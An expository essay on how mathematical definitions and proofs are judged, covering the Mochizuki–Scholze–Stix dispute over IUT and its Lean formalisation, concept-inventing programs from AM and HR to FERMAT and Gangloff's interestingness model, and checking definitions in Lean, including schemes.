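- Hodge theater: a package of data built from the curve with one point removed. It includes the curve's fundamental group, which records its unbranched coverings, and systems of numbers on which the group acts.
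- Frobenioid: a kind of category that keeps track of multiplication and divisibility. The version that matters here amounts to a copy of the real line for each prime (and each infinite place), with fixed rates for converting between copies.
- Prime strip: coarser data extracted from a Hodge theater, with one piece for each prime.
- Pilot object: a chosen element of a prime strip. The q-pilot uses a root of q_v at each bad prime, and the Θ-pilot uses that root's powers with exponents 1, 4, 9 and so on.
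- Θ-link: a matching between the prime strip of the Θ-pilot in one Hodge theater and that of the q-pilot in another.
- log-link: a connection between Hodge theaters that uses the p-adic logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition.

Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, gives a toy version of the main idea. It glues together two copies of the integers by matching each non-zero x in the second copy with x³ in the first. The gluing preserves multiplication but not addition. For example, 2·3 = 6 in the second copy becomes 8·27 = 216 in the first, which is true, but 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 1 + 8 = 27, which is false.

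Let h = log|x|, so that cubing x turns h into 3h. If some procedure could use the shared data to describe both additions at once, with an error of at most C in the logarithms, it might show that 3h is at most h + C, which would bound h by C/2. Mochizuki concedes that for the integers this looks "hopelessly intractable" at first. It works modulo p with pth powers in place of cubes, because the Frobenius map preserves addition there. In IUT, the Θ-link takes the place of cubing, and Theorem 3.11 of the third paper provides what Mochizuki considers the common description. Corollary 3.12 then compares the two pilots.

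### A missing factor of j²

*Easy as ABC* (2022) recounts that workshops in 2015 and 2016 did not persuade outsiders. Frank Calegari, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018), wrote that mathematicians were reluctant to call the proof wrong because nobody could point to a definite error. In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the theory with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix concluded that Corollary 3.12 has no proof and that small changes would not fix the problem.

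Their objection comes down to a short calculation. Let D be the size of the q-pilot and let d measure ramification in the number field. The theory also uses an auxiliary prime ℓ, and the exponents in the Θ-pilot are j² for j from 1 to (ℓ − 1)/2. The real argument needs a large ℓ, but ℓ = 7 shows what happens. The values of j are then 1, 2 and 3, with average 2, and their squares have average 14/3. If we ignore error terms, Mochizuki's corollary gives

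−D ≤ 2d − (14/3)D,

which rearranges to D ≤ (6/11)d. This is the kind of bound that abc needs. Scholze and Stix argue that his reasoning supports only the inequality without the squares,

−D ≤ 2d − D,

which amounts to 0 ≤ 2d and tells us nothing about the curve.

The squares disappear when sizes are compared. Each Hodge theater has its own copies of the real numbers, and comparing the pilots requires identifying all of these copies. The Θ-link matches the two pilots as abstract generators. To make the abstract Θ-pilot represent the size of the actual powers, one has to rescale by j² on one side only. A number carried all the way around the diagram of identifications is then multiplied by j², and making the identifications consistent removes this factor.

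They raised this on the fourth day. On the fifth, Mochizuki answered that the diagram does commute up to certain "indeterminacies", ambiguities the theory permits. Scholze and Stix replied in their write-up that absorbing j² would require an ambiguity of a factor of order ℓ² or more, which would make the inequality useless.

### Do the copies need to be different?

This is also a dispute about definitions. Scholze and Stix observe that choosing a Hodge theater is equivalent, in the category-theoretic sense, to choosing a curve isomorphic to the original one. They rely on a theorem of Mochizuki's, which they call "striking", that the fundamental group determines the curve for the curves in question. They therefore see no reason to keep isomorphic theaters distinct, and identify them all in the obvious way. Theorem 3.11 then "does not become false, but trivial".

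Mochizuki replied that this discards the content. In the toy example, if the two copies of the integers were identified number by number, the gluing would imply that x = x³. He says the theory exists to handle two additions that cannot be matched in this way. In *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTch)* (2018), he also complained that his critics had expressed doubts "in a rather vague form" without proving their negative claims.

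His general point is correct. The circle and the line with two origins are both made by gluing two copies of the real line, and only the gluing map differs. Anyone who identified the two copies along the identity would not get the circle. But a student can prove that the circle is compact and the line with two origins is not, so the difference in gluing has consequences that nobody disputes. Scholze and Stix asked at length what would go wrong if they chose the obvious identifications, and did not find Mochizuki's explanations convincing. The mathematician David Roberts, in a comment on Woit's *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, compares the labels to two people putting their names on their own copies of the complex numbers.

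In the same discussion, James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length, offers a less dismissive comparison. He says that using separate "universes" is like running the two sides of a faulty equation on different computers, so that no error message appears. Boyd came to share the critics' concerns about the set-up, and Mochizuki denounced his account.

The critics' case also has a weak point, because they analysed only a simplified theory. They said they were certain that the problem would survive once the subtleties were restored, but they did not restore them. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, rejects both positions. He argues that Mochizuki never defined his "arithmetic holomorphic structures" precisely enough to show that two different ones exist, and that Scholze and Stix were wrong to infer that two cannot exist. He claims to have supplied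 the missing definition and completed the proof. According to Woit, Mochizuki and Scholze both disagree with Joshi, and the experts Woit consulted were pessimistic.

### Publication did not end the argument

The *Publications* of RIMS accepted the papers in April 2020 and published them in 2021. Mochizuki is the journal's editor in chief, but its editors said he took no part in the decision, according to *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020). Masaki Kashiwara, who led the examination of the theory, acknowledged that its many new notions were hard to understand. Scholze told Kyodo News that his position was "unchanged", and later wrote in a review that the theory was "clearly insufficient to prove the ABC conjecture".

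Acceptance by a journal normally lets people who have not read a proof rely on those who have. That failed here because the experts who endorsed the proof could not get other experts to follow the disputed step. mathbabe's *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (2012) put the duty to convince on the author, while Ivan Fesenko, a prominent supporter of IUT, held that sceptics had not done the necessary two years of continuous study, as Woit's *Scholze and Stix on the Mochizuki Proof* reports. Fesenko's standard would be reasonable if readers who met it could then explain the step to others, but otherwise it protects a bad definition from criticism as well as a good one.

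### The attempts to use Lean

Two overlapping groups are now working on a Lean version of IUT. In April 2026, Mochizuki set out a five-stage plan, and the first stage covers the passage from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. His group was still in the early, "skeletal" part of that stage and had not released its code. He values Lean mainly as a way to communicate IUT's logic, which he considers simple.

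The other group is Project LANA, described in ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA* (2026). Fumiharu Kato leads it, and its core members include Hoshi, Kiran Kedlaya, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz. Commelin and Topaz led the Lean check of the theorem on liquid vector spaces. On 17 July 2026 the project presented an interim report, summarised in ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026). The project's members were suspending judgment. Many could not see how the papers get from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12, and in particular why two calculations of the size of the q-pilot are "tautologically equivalent". They ruled out neither a gap nor their own failure to understand. Scholze and Stix had criticised the same passage eight years earlier.

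A labour shortage no longer explains the delay very well. In an October 2026 interview, Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says that AI took 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, a task for which Kevin Buzzard had planned five years. The next month, UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reported that AI agents had translated some 7,654 pages of algebraic geometry and related subjects into Lean. In both cases, experts already agreed on what the arguments were.

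A complete Lean proof of abc would settle the conjecture, provided the code passed the kind of tests that Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends. Timothy Chow makes this point in the discussion on Woit's blog, and adds that any remaining quarrel about labels would be a side show. He is right about abc, whose statement mentions only whole numbers, but the quarrel over the definitions would become more interesting because people could experiment. They could identify all the Hodge theaters with one another in the code and see whether the proof still went through. If it did, Scholze and Stix would have been wrong about the theorem but right that the distinctions were unnecessary. If it failed at a particular line, Mochizuki would finally have a clear example of why the copies must be different.

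A partial success would be harder to interpret. Code for Mochizuki's first stage would take Theorem 3.11 as given and derive the corollary. Whoever wrote it could, perhaps unintentionally, include the disputed comparison in the formal version of the theorem, which would make the derivation easy. Readers would still have to check that version against what the papers prove.

A failed attempt at formalization would settle even less, because Mochizuki could always blame the people writing the code. Chow explains that a formal method can show that someone lacks a claimed proof only by disproving the theorem, and almost nobody expects abc to be false.

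### What the theory's supporters could not point to

Scholze's first paper on perfectoid spaces proved new cases of a conjecture about ordinary varieties, and specialists could follow the proof. IUT was also meant to prove a theorem about ordinary objects, but the argument depends on the one step that outsiders could not follow. The later numerical estimates from Mochizuki's circle depend on the same step, so they are not independent evidence.

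IUT produced no intermediate results that outsiders accepted. Grothendieck had proved three of the four Weil conjectures by 1964 (Inference, 2019), ten years before Deligne proved the last. A comparable result for IUT might have been a weaker bound on c that still improved on the known ones, with a proof other number theorists could check.

The framework could also have recovered a theorem that people already trusted, such as the polynomial version of abc. If a, b and c are polynomials with complex coefficients, not all constant and with no common factor, and a + b = c, then each has degree less than the number of distinct roots of the product abc. This theorem has a short proof, which readers could have compared line by line with a proof in the new language. Mochizuki does connect his approach to known mathematics, including Faltings's work on the heights of elliptic curves. But he uses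 these cases to illustrate his strategy, and they do not need Hodge theaters.

The theory also lacked independent users. Fesenko told Quanta Magazine that between 12 and 18 mathematicians who had studied the proof in depth believed it was correct, but Brian Conrad had noted that only people in "Mochizuki's orbit" vouched for it. A judge in 2012 could have asked for an intermediate result or a recovered theorem without reading past the introduction. The absence of such results would have been a reason to wait, but not to reject the theory, since Krull's prime ideals had also produced little when his audience laughed at them.

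Some of the mathematics in the papers interests researchers for reasons other than abc. Boyd reports that researchers in anabelian geometry, which reconstructs spaces from their fundamental groups, are interested in Mochizuki's reconstruction algorithms. He thinks the algorithms can be separated from the rest of IUT because they have a different history. If so, their success would support anabelian geometry but give little support to Hodge theaters or the Θ-link. Benjamin Collas, who works in Kyoto and finds many of IUT's concepts helpful, is organising an international research year for 2027 and 2028. According to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*, he also wants to discuss approaches outside the disputed theory with a wider circle of colleagues.

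## Programs that invent concepts and score them

A program that invents definitions can combine a few starting notions into millions of new ones, almost all of them worthless, so it needs a rule for choosing which to keep. Since the 1970s that rule has usually been a score for how interesting a concept is. The concepts the programs kept were often good, but people usually knew them already, so it is hard to tell whether a score works or whether its author built knowledge of those concepts into it.

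### AM and the prime numbers

*AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes a program of the same name that starts with 115 simple concepts, such as equality, set union and deleting an element. Each concept is a record with about 25 slots for its definition, examples, generalisations and so on. Most slots start empty, and Lenat built in nothing about numbers or proofs.

All AM does is pick a slot in a concept's record and try to fill it. It has 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, which suggest tasks, carry them out and rate the results. AM keeps the tasks on an agenda, each with reasons for doing it, and always takes the one with the best reasons. One slot holds a number for the concept's worth. Examples can raise this rating, as can links to highly rated concepts. AM drops concepts that rate poorly and gives the best ones their own records, whose empty slots become new tasks.

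One heuristic led AM to the primes. It applies to any function f from a set A to an ordered set B, and it picks out the members of A that f sends to the extremes of B. If f(n) is the list of divisors of n and the lists are ordered by length, the primes have the shortest lists, with two divisors each, apart from 1, which has only one. The numbers at the other extreme, such as 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60, have more divisors than any smaller number. These were new to Lenat, but Srinivasa Ramanujan had published a long paper about them in 1915.

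Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* reports that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in an hour, along with theorems such as unique factorisation. AM couldn't prove theorems, so it could only check them on examples. It found some familiar concepts in unfamiliar forms. For instance, when it restricted addition to primes, it got the triples of primes with p + q = r. The sum of two odd primes is even and greater than 2, so p or q must be 2, and the other two primes differ by 2, which makes them twin primes.

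Lenat counted a concept as discovered once AM had defined it and rated it worth investigating. He reported that AM found nothing by itself that was new to mankind.

### Why AM stalled

After AM had worked through elementary number theory, it produced little of value. Lenat's first explanation was that its heuristics suited sets and that it could not find new ones suited to numbers. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, recall that it had seemed straightforward to fix this by letting the program explore heuristics as one more field. Lenat (1983) tried this in EURISKO, whose heuristics can modify and rate other heuristics. He applied it to eight subjects, including number theory, microchip design and naval fleet design.

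EURISKO's fleets won a national war-game tournament in 1981. Every battle in a war game has a winner, which gives the program a way to score its fleets. Mathematical definitions have no comparable test, so someone has to decide whether they are interesting.

Lenat and John Seely Brown found a deeper explanation for AM's early success, which they published in full in 1984. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language LISP, and it made new concepts by editing old ones. A LISP program for the equality of two lists works roughly like this:

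- Two empty lists are equal, and an empty list never equals a non-empty one.
- Two non-empty lists are equal if their first entries are equal and the remaining lists are equal.

If we delete the condition about first entries, the program removes one entry at a time from both lists and checks that they run out together, so it now tests whether the lists have the same length. AM made this change to generalise equality, because it had found very few examples of equal sets. It then used the new relation, "has the same length as", to reach the natural numbers.

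Small edits worked so well because LISP is close enough to elementary mathematics that a short program with a piece missing often still means something. The same edits to a long definition, or to a heuristic, mostly produce nonsense. On this account, AM made its discoveries in large part because of the notation.

Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna made a more damaging criticism, also in 1984. They argued that Lenat's general description of AM did not match the details he had published. He described a simple, uniform method, but some of the rules were too vague for anyone to reprogram, and others seemed to perform special functions at exactly the points where AM made its famous discoveries. A rule written to produce the natural numbers would be the programming equivalent of a gerrymandered definition.

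Lenat's own experiments partly address this. AM still worked after he altered its numerical ratings, and it was almost as productive when he added two dozen concepts from plane geometry. But he also found that a few of the starting concepts he had chosen, including equality, had a very large effect on what it did.

### HR and the refactorable numbers

In the late 1990s, Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh replaced AM's hundreds of heuristics with a handful of general production rules, which build new concepts from old ones. They called their program HR, after Hardy and Ramanujan. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, restate these rules for a newer system. Three of them are enough to build HR's best-known concept from the relation "k divides n":

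- Size counts the values of k that meet the condition. This gives τ(n), the number of divisors of n.
- Compose feeds one concept into another. Here it gives "τ(n) divides m".
- Match sets two variables equal. With m = n, we get "τ(n) divides n".

Colton called a number refactorable if the count of its divisors is itself one of its divisors. For example, 12 is refactorable because it has six divisors and 6 divides 12, but 10 is not, because it has four divisors and 4 does not divide 10. The sequence begins 1, 2, 8, 9, 12, 18, 24, 36.

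The definition has consequences that nobody designed it to have. For example, every odd refactorable number is a square. All the divisors of an odd number are odd, so if τ(n) divides an odd n, then τ(n) is odd. Divisors come in pairs k and n/k, so their number is odd only when some k equals n/k, which makes n a square. There are also infinitely many refactorable numbers, since for any prime p the number p^(p−1) has p divisors.

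The standard online encyclopedia of integer sequences did not contain the refactorable numbers when HR produced them. Colton later learned that Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper had defined them in 1990 under the name "tau numbers". The concept was therefore not new, but HR's rediscovery of it is better evidence for HR than AM's rediscovery of primes is for AM, because Colton could not have steered his program towards a concept he had never heard of. The rediscovery is also some evidence that the concept is natural, as it was when two pairs of authors reached condensed and pyknotic sets. There is much less evidence that the concept is fruitful, since hardly anything else in number theory depends on it.

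HR rated its concepts with several measures. Tsoukalas and colleagues reimplemented five:

- Applicability is the share of known cases that satisfy the concept.
- Comprehensibility is 1 divided by the number of steps needed to build the concept.
- Parsimony is 1 divided by the number of inputs and outputs.
- Productivity is the share of other concepts that the program has built from this one.
- Novelty is meant to reward a concept whose examples differ from those of other concepts.

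Of the numbers from 1 to 100, 50 are even, 25 are prime and 16 are refactorable. Applicability therefore ranks even numbers above primes, and it gives its highest score to a property that every number has. Parsimony gives the three concepts the same score because each is a property of a single number. Productivity is the closest of these measures to fruitfulness, but it counts only what the program has built, and a program can build any amount of worthless material on a bad definition.

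Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, from the 1980s, avoided the problem by proposing conjectures about existing concepts. It searched tables of graphs (networks of points and lines) for inequalities that held in every case, and kept those that earlier conjectures did not imply, as Gangloff recounts in *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026). One conjecture, which Fan Chung proved in 1988, was that the average distance between points in a connected graph is at most the size of the largest set of points with no line between any two of them. Mathematicians can prove or refute a conjecture like this regardless of where it came from, but they cannot settle a definition that way.

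### FERMAT: letting the score evolve

Lenat and Colton wrote their interest measures by hand. Tsoukalas and colleagues asked whether a computer could find a better measure, and built an environment called FERMAT to search for one. A theory in FERMAT is a graph of definitions, conjectures and theorems, with links that record what was built from what. At each step a program can apply one of nine rules that make definitions or one of four that make conjectures, or it can send a conjecture to Z3, an automatic prover, which has two seconds to find a proof or a counterexample.

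The researchers drew up a list in advance, and the program earns one point for each item on the list that it produces. For number theory, they chose 180 definitions, theorems and conjectures, mostly from an introductory textbook. These range from simple facts about divisibility to the Goldbach conjecture. They chose another 67 for the field with 27 elements.

A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then wrote short Python programs that score concepts. FERMAT used each program to decide which concepts to build on, and the programs that earned the most points became examples for the next round. This is an existing method called FunSearch. The researchers' variant, EvoAbstract, adds a step every eight rounds in which the language model extracts useful subroutines from the best programs and puts them in a shared library.

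The table shows how many listed items each method found on average in a run of 60 seconds, from three starting points.

| How the program chose concepts | Zero, successor and equality | Basic arithmetic | Field with 27 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| HR's comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| HR's five measures, equally weighted | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| Best of 64 programs by GPT-4o, no evolution | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
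| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

Evolution more than doubled the score for basic arithmetic and for the finite field, but helped much less from the smallest starting point. The results give no reason to prefer EvoAbstract to FunSearch. EvoAbstract won only on basic arithmetic, and its margin of 1.6 items was small compared with the standard deviation of 10.5 across its four runs there. HR's novelty measure did about as badly as random choice. That may be an unfair test, because the formula the researchers print gives a concept a higher, not lower, score when many others share its examples.

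The evolved programs reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and τ from zero, successor and equality. They also reached powers and primality from basic arithmetic. In the finite field, they defined the sum x + x + x but did not find that it is always 0. They found few of the listed theorems and conjectures from any starting point. They also scored equality too highly, which filled the theories with redundant statements. By the time a run reached primality, its theory was usually too big for it to explore the primes much.

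Even the best average is about 24 of the 180 items. The researchers chose all 180 beforehand, so a new concept scores nothing, however good it is. They used the same list to evolve the programs and to report their final scores. The experiment therefore shows that evolution can find a score that leads programs towards the concepts in a particular textbook. To learn whether such a score works for good concepts in general, researchers would have to evolve it on one subject, such as number theory, and then test it on held-out items from another.

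### The cube and the picture frame

When Z3 finds a counterexample, FERMAT marks the conjecture as false and leaves the definitions alone. Mathematicians often change the definitions instead. Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* follows one such case over about a century and a half.

In 1758 Leonhard Euler proposed that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a square picture frame made of four straight pieces of wood with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. The frame has four vertices at each corner, four faces on each piece of wood, and 32 edges, of which 16 run along the wood and 16 are at the joints.

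Even the counting depends on definitions. If we ignore the joints on the front and back of the frame, each of those sides becomes a single face shaped like a square ring. The frame then has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces, and 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. Euler's formula appears to hold only because the two ring-shaped faces happen to offset the effect of the hole.

Lakatos's students try several ways to save the formula. One is to say that a picture frame was never a real polyhedron and rewrite the definition to exclude it. Lakatos calls this "monster-barring", and it produces gerrymandered definitions because each new counterexample requires a new clause. Another is to restrict the formula to convex polyhedra. That is safe but excludes too much, since a cube with a pyramid-shaped dent in one face isn't convex but still gives 9 − 16 + 9 = 2.

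Looking at the proof is better. Augustin-Louis Cauchy removes one face of the polyhedron, which lowers V − E + F by 1, and stretches the remaining surface flat. He then draws diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change. Finally, he removes triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and a vertex, so the total again doesn't change. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the original polyhedron gives 2.

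The proof fails at the second step for the picture frame, because you can't stretch a frame flat after removing one face. Lakatos advises turning the failed step into a condition. The theorem then concerns polyhedra that you can stretch flat after removing a face, including the dented cube. He calls this a proof-generated concept. It too makes a particular theorem true, so it needs some other use before we can say it isn't gerrymandered.

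That use came from asking what the number measures when it isn't 2. For a closed orientable surface in one piece, V − E + F = 2 − 2g, where g is the number of holes like the one in the frame. By the end of the nineteenth century, Poincaré had a second description in terms of Betti numbers. For a surface, b₀ counts the separate pieces, b₁ the independent loops that do not bound any part of the surface, and b₂ the closed shells. The two descriptions agree:

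V − E + F = b₀ − b₁ + b₂.

This number is the Euler characteristic. To prove the formula, let one matrix, ∂₁, send each edge to its end minus its start, and let another, ∂₂, send each face to the edges around it, with signs for direction. Write r₁ and r₂ for their ranks, the dimensions of their sets of outputs. Then

b₀ = V − r₁, b₁ = (E − r₁) − r₂, b₂ = F − r₂.

In the alternating sum, r₁ and r₂ cancel. For the cube, r₁ = 7 and r₂ = 5, so the Betti numbers are 1, 0 and 1. For the frame, r₁ and r₂ are both 15, so the Betti numbers are 1, 2 and 1. One of the frame's two loops runs around the opening, and the other runs around the wood.

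### A machine recovers the Euler characteristic

In *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026), Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues set a program the task of finding both descriptions and connecting them, drawing on Lakatos's history for the design. Their data were the matrices ∂₁ and ∂₂ for 50 to 200 triangulated examples of each kind of surface. The simplest set had spheres and tori (doughnut surfaces, like the frame). Other sets added Klein bottles, which are closed surfaces with only one side, or surfaces in several pieces.

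One agent proposes statements. It builds formulas from arithmetic, logical symbols and the heights, widths, ranks and nullities of the two matrices, and looks for ones that fit the data. The nullity of a matrix is the dimension of the set of inputs it sends to 0. The agent starts without V − E + F or the Betti numbers. A second, "skeptical" agent controls how much weight each surface gets, so it can show the first agent counterexamples. The system translates each statement into Lean and tries to prove it. A proof ends the round and gives the first agent a large reward and the second an equally large penalty. The first agent also gets small rewards for longer statements.

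The full system found statements that use both descriptions. For spheres and tori, the researchers supplied b₀ = 1 and b₂ = 1 as premises, and one of the statements the system found amounts to "if b₁ = 0, then V − E + F is not 0". For surfaces in several pieces, the only premise was the rank–nullity theorem, and the system found the equivalent of "if V − E + F = b₂, then b₀ = b₁".

The researchers then ran ablations on the spheres and tori, removing one part of the system at a time. The first two columns give the share of statements that contained each expression. The third gives the share of proved statements that contained either.

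| Version | V − E + F | b₁ | Either, among proved statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.5% | 5.7% | 12.7% |
| No reward for proofs | 2.4% | 3.2% | 7.0% |
| No skeptical agent | 2.4% | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| Formula search alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The formula search alone made 750 statements without producing either expression, so learning from feedback matters. The rewards for proofs seem to help with b₁, but they made almost no difference to how often V − E + F appeared. The b₁ result fits Lakatos's view that trying to prove something shapes the concept. Only the full system completed the task on this data.

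The system had a lot of help, though, because turning a surface into these two matrices was a large part of the historical discovery. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they could not entirely control for this. b₁ is the nullity of ∂₁ minus the rank of ∂₂, so a program that has both as variables needs only one subtraction to find it. The number theorist Michael Harris had posed a harder challenge: give a machine Euclid's axioms and wait for it to rediscover the Euler characteristic from its own constructions. The researchers say that their result "essentially" meets this challenge, which seems too generous.

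The statements they print are also weaker than Euler's. Only one of the nine concludes that V − E + F = 2, and it is vacuously true because it assumes that b₁ is both 0 and 2. Two more count as proved but, as printed, do not follow from the stated premises. One says that if b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 1, then b₀ = 1. That is true of closed orientable surfaces, but the rank–nullity theorem puts no upper limit on V, so b₀, which equals V − r₁, need not be 1.

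The equation b₀ = b₂ may be the most interesting item in the list, although the system failed to prove it. It holds for every surface in the data set that produced it, and it is a case of Poincaré duality, the theorem that Vietoris preserved by changing his definition of a manifold. It scored 0 for proof because it does not follow from linear algebra alone. A person who knows topology recognises it at once, but the system could not distinguish it from a false guess that also scored 0.

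### Learning from what mathematicians single out

In a paper dated November 2026, Gangloff instead treats interest as observable in what mathematicians choose to highlight. Gangloff studied a version of Mathlib, the shared Lean library, with 237,115 theorems written by hand. Contributors mark 3,205 of these as the main results of a file, curators put some on lists such as Freek Wiedijk's "100 theorems", and comments refer to 1,684 by name.

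For each theorem, Gangloff measured features such as the length of the statement, the length of the proof relative to it, the longest chain of earlier results below it, and the range of subfields the proof draws on. Each feature becomes a percentile within the theorem's subfield. If φ is the list of these percentiles, the model estimates the chance that people single out the theorem as

1/(1 + e^−(b + w·φ)),

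where the weights w say how much each feature counts and b sets the overall rate. Gangloff fitted the weights on some files and tested them on others. The test takes a theorem that people singled out and one from the same subfield that they did not, and asks how often the model ranks the first one higher. Guessing gives 0.5.

The model scored 0.78 for main results, 0.83 for curated lists and 0.83 for named theorems. The best single feature, the length of the chain of earlier results, scored 0.71 to 0.73. A language model that saw only the statements scored 0.76, 0.81 and 0.77, and it matched the feature-based model on main results and named theorems when it also saw the proofs. Adding information about how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve the scores.

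These scores could reflect the habits of Mathlib's contributors, so Gangloff tested the weights outside Mathlib. A model fitted to Mathlib predicted which theorems in Metamath, another formal library, belong to the "100 theorems" almost as well as a model fitted to Metamath (0.77 against 0.78). The approach was much weaker on ordinary research papers, where features of the statement scored 0.53 at predicting which results authors put in their introductions, and features of the proof scored 0.63.

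Gangloff also trained the model on the curated lists as they stood at four dates in 2024 and 2025. The model then ranked the theorems that curators added later at 0.80 to 0.85. But most of these were classics, such as Roth's theorem on arithmetic progressions, so the result is evidence that the model can predict what curators will add, and little evidence that it can judge new mathematics.

A program exploring on its own constantly has to choose between near copies of a statement, a task the trained model nearly fails. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of 1,467 theorems, then tested whether the trained model could pick out the real ones. With trivial variants removed, it chose correctly in 62% of groups, against 26% for guessing. Most of this advantage came from the text just before each theorem in its file, which the theorem's author had written to lead up to it. Without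 that text, and with the trivial variants included, the model chose correctly in 33% of groups, against 21% for guessing. When Gangloff left special cases out of the training and also removed features that give away how a variant was made, the model usually preferred the special case to the real theorem.

Definitions were harder still. Mathlib's contributors mark 2,735 of its 43,306 handwritten definitions as main definitions. The features that worked for theorems scored 0.61 on these, and the language model scored 0.55. Weights fitted to theorems, this time with later use included, scored 0.52, barely better than guessing. Later use scored highest, at 0.68, but even that leaves many mistakes.

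Gangloff then took 7,577 definitions that existed in July 2024 and tried to predict which ones people would use most by 2026. Given how much people already used a definition, its form did not improve the prediction. Gangloff therefore advises that an explorer program keep a new definition provisionally, try to prove things with it, and judge it by the results.

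## Definitions in a proof assistant: checking that they say what was meant

Gangloff advises judging a new definition by what one can prove with it, but this makes sense only if the definition matches what its author meant. Lean doesn't check whether the definition matches that meaning or whether it is useful.

### What Lean checks

Every expression in Lean has a type, such as "natural number" or "function from natural numbers to natural numbers". A definition consists of a name, a type and a body, and Lean checks that the body has that type. Some types require proofs. For instance, a continuous map is a function paired with a proof that it is continuous, so nobody can define one without supplying the proof. But if someone has defined "continuous" wrongly, Lean will check the proof against that wrong definition.

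The worst case is a definition that nothing satisfies. An ordered field is a field with an order that respects addition and multiplication. Let a *tidy field* be an ordered field with finitely many elements. Lean accepts this definition, and both conditions are familiar, since the rationals are an ordered field and the numbers modulo 5 are a finite one. But no field satisfies both, because 1 is greater than 0 in an ordered field, so adding 1 repeatedly gives 0 < 1 < 1 + 1 < …, an endless list of different elements.

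Every statement about all tidy fields is therefore true. One can prove that every tidy field has exactly twelve elements, and also that every one has exactly thirteen. The two theorems don't contradict each other, because only an actual tidy field could make either false. The clash between the two conditions is easy to see here, but it might not be in a definition with thirty clauses, and someone could spend a long time proving theorems about objects that don't exist. Giving one example of an object that satisfies the definition rules this out.

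### Schemes: three versions of one definition

In late 2017, Kevin Buzzard and two first-year undergraduates at Imperial College London, Chris Hughes and Kenny Lau, began to define schemes in Lean. Nobody had put the full definition into a proof assistant before. *Schemes in Lean* (Buzzard, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) explains why the definition took three attempts.

The trouble came from the ring R[1/f], which consists of the fractions a/fⁿ. These are the functions on the part of Spec R where f does not vanish. Different elements, such as x² and −x³, can vanish at exactly the same points. Mathematicians treat the two resulting rings as the same, and textbooks call them "canonically" isomorphic without defining the word. In Lean they are different rings because they consist of different sets of fractions. Reid Barton suggested allowing every element that vanishes nowhere on the region as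 a denominator, which removes the need to choose an f.

In *stacks project / schemes*, Buzzard (2018) told other Lean users on 28 February that the group nearly had "the mathematically correct definition" of a scheme, though it was far from ready for Mathlib. Computer scientists among them were sceptical, because programmers run small tests on their code and an untested definition might contain an error. So the group set out to test the definition by proving that an affine scheme, which is Spec R for some ring R, is a scheme.

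This required a proof that functions on Spec R glue together properly, even though it sounds like a tautology. The group had not needed that proof to write the definition. In proving it, the group ran into the same trouble with R[1/f][1/g] and R[1/fg], which are isomorphic but not equal. One line in the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry, became several hundred lines of Lean. *Simple Type Theory is not too Simple* (2021), which describes schemes in the proof assistant Isabelle, later used the same theorem as its benchmark.

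So the first version was correct, but it was too awkward to build on. For the second, which Ramon Fernández Mir wrote in 2018 and 2019, the group replaced "the" ring of fractions with a test that any ring can pass. Let S be a set of allowed denominators in R that contains 1 and is closed under multiplication. By Neil Strickland's definition, a ring T with a map from R is a *localisation* of R at S if

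- every element of S has an inverse in T,
- every element of T is a fraction with its numerator from R and its denominator from S,
- an element of R becomes 0 in T exactly when some element of S times it is 0 in R.

If R is the integers and S is the powers of 2, the ring of fractions whose denominators are powers of 2 passes. The rational numbers fail the second condition because they include 1/3. The ring with only one element, in which 0 = 1, passes the first two conditions but fails the third.

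One can also define a localisation by a universal property, or as any ring isomorphic to the explicit ring of fractions. Both definitions are equivalent to Strickland's, so all three are equally faithful. But Strickland's shortened the code by hundreds of lines, because it was enough to show that R[1/f][1/g] satisfies his definition of R[1/fg]. The main lemma about rings was also easy to reprove, because the old proof had used only his three facts about localisations. His definition is close to what Lakatos called a proof-generated concept.

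Buzzard and colleagues call the choice between equivalent definitions an implementation issue, not a mathematical question. They are right that the same theorems are true either way. But within about two years, they were able to compare two definitions by how much work each took to prove the same result. The comparison is not perfectly fair, since the group had more experience the second time.

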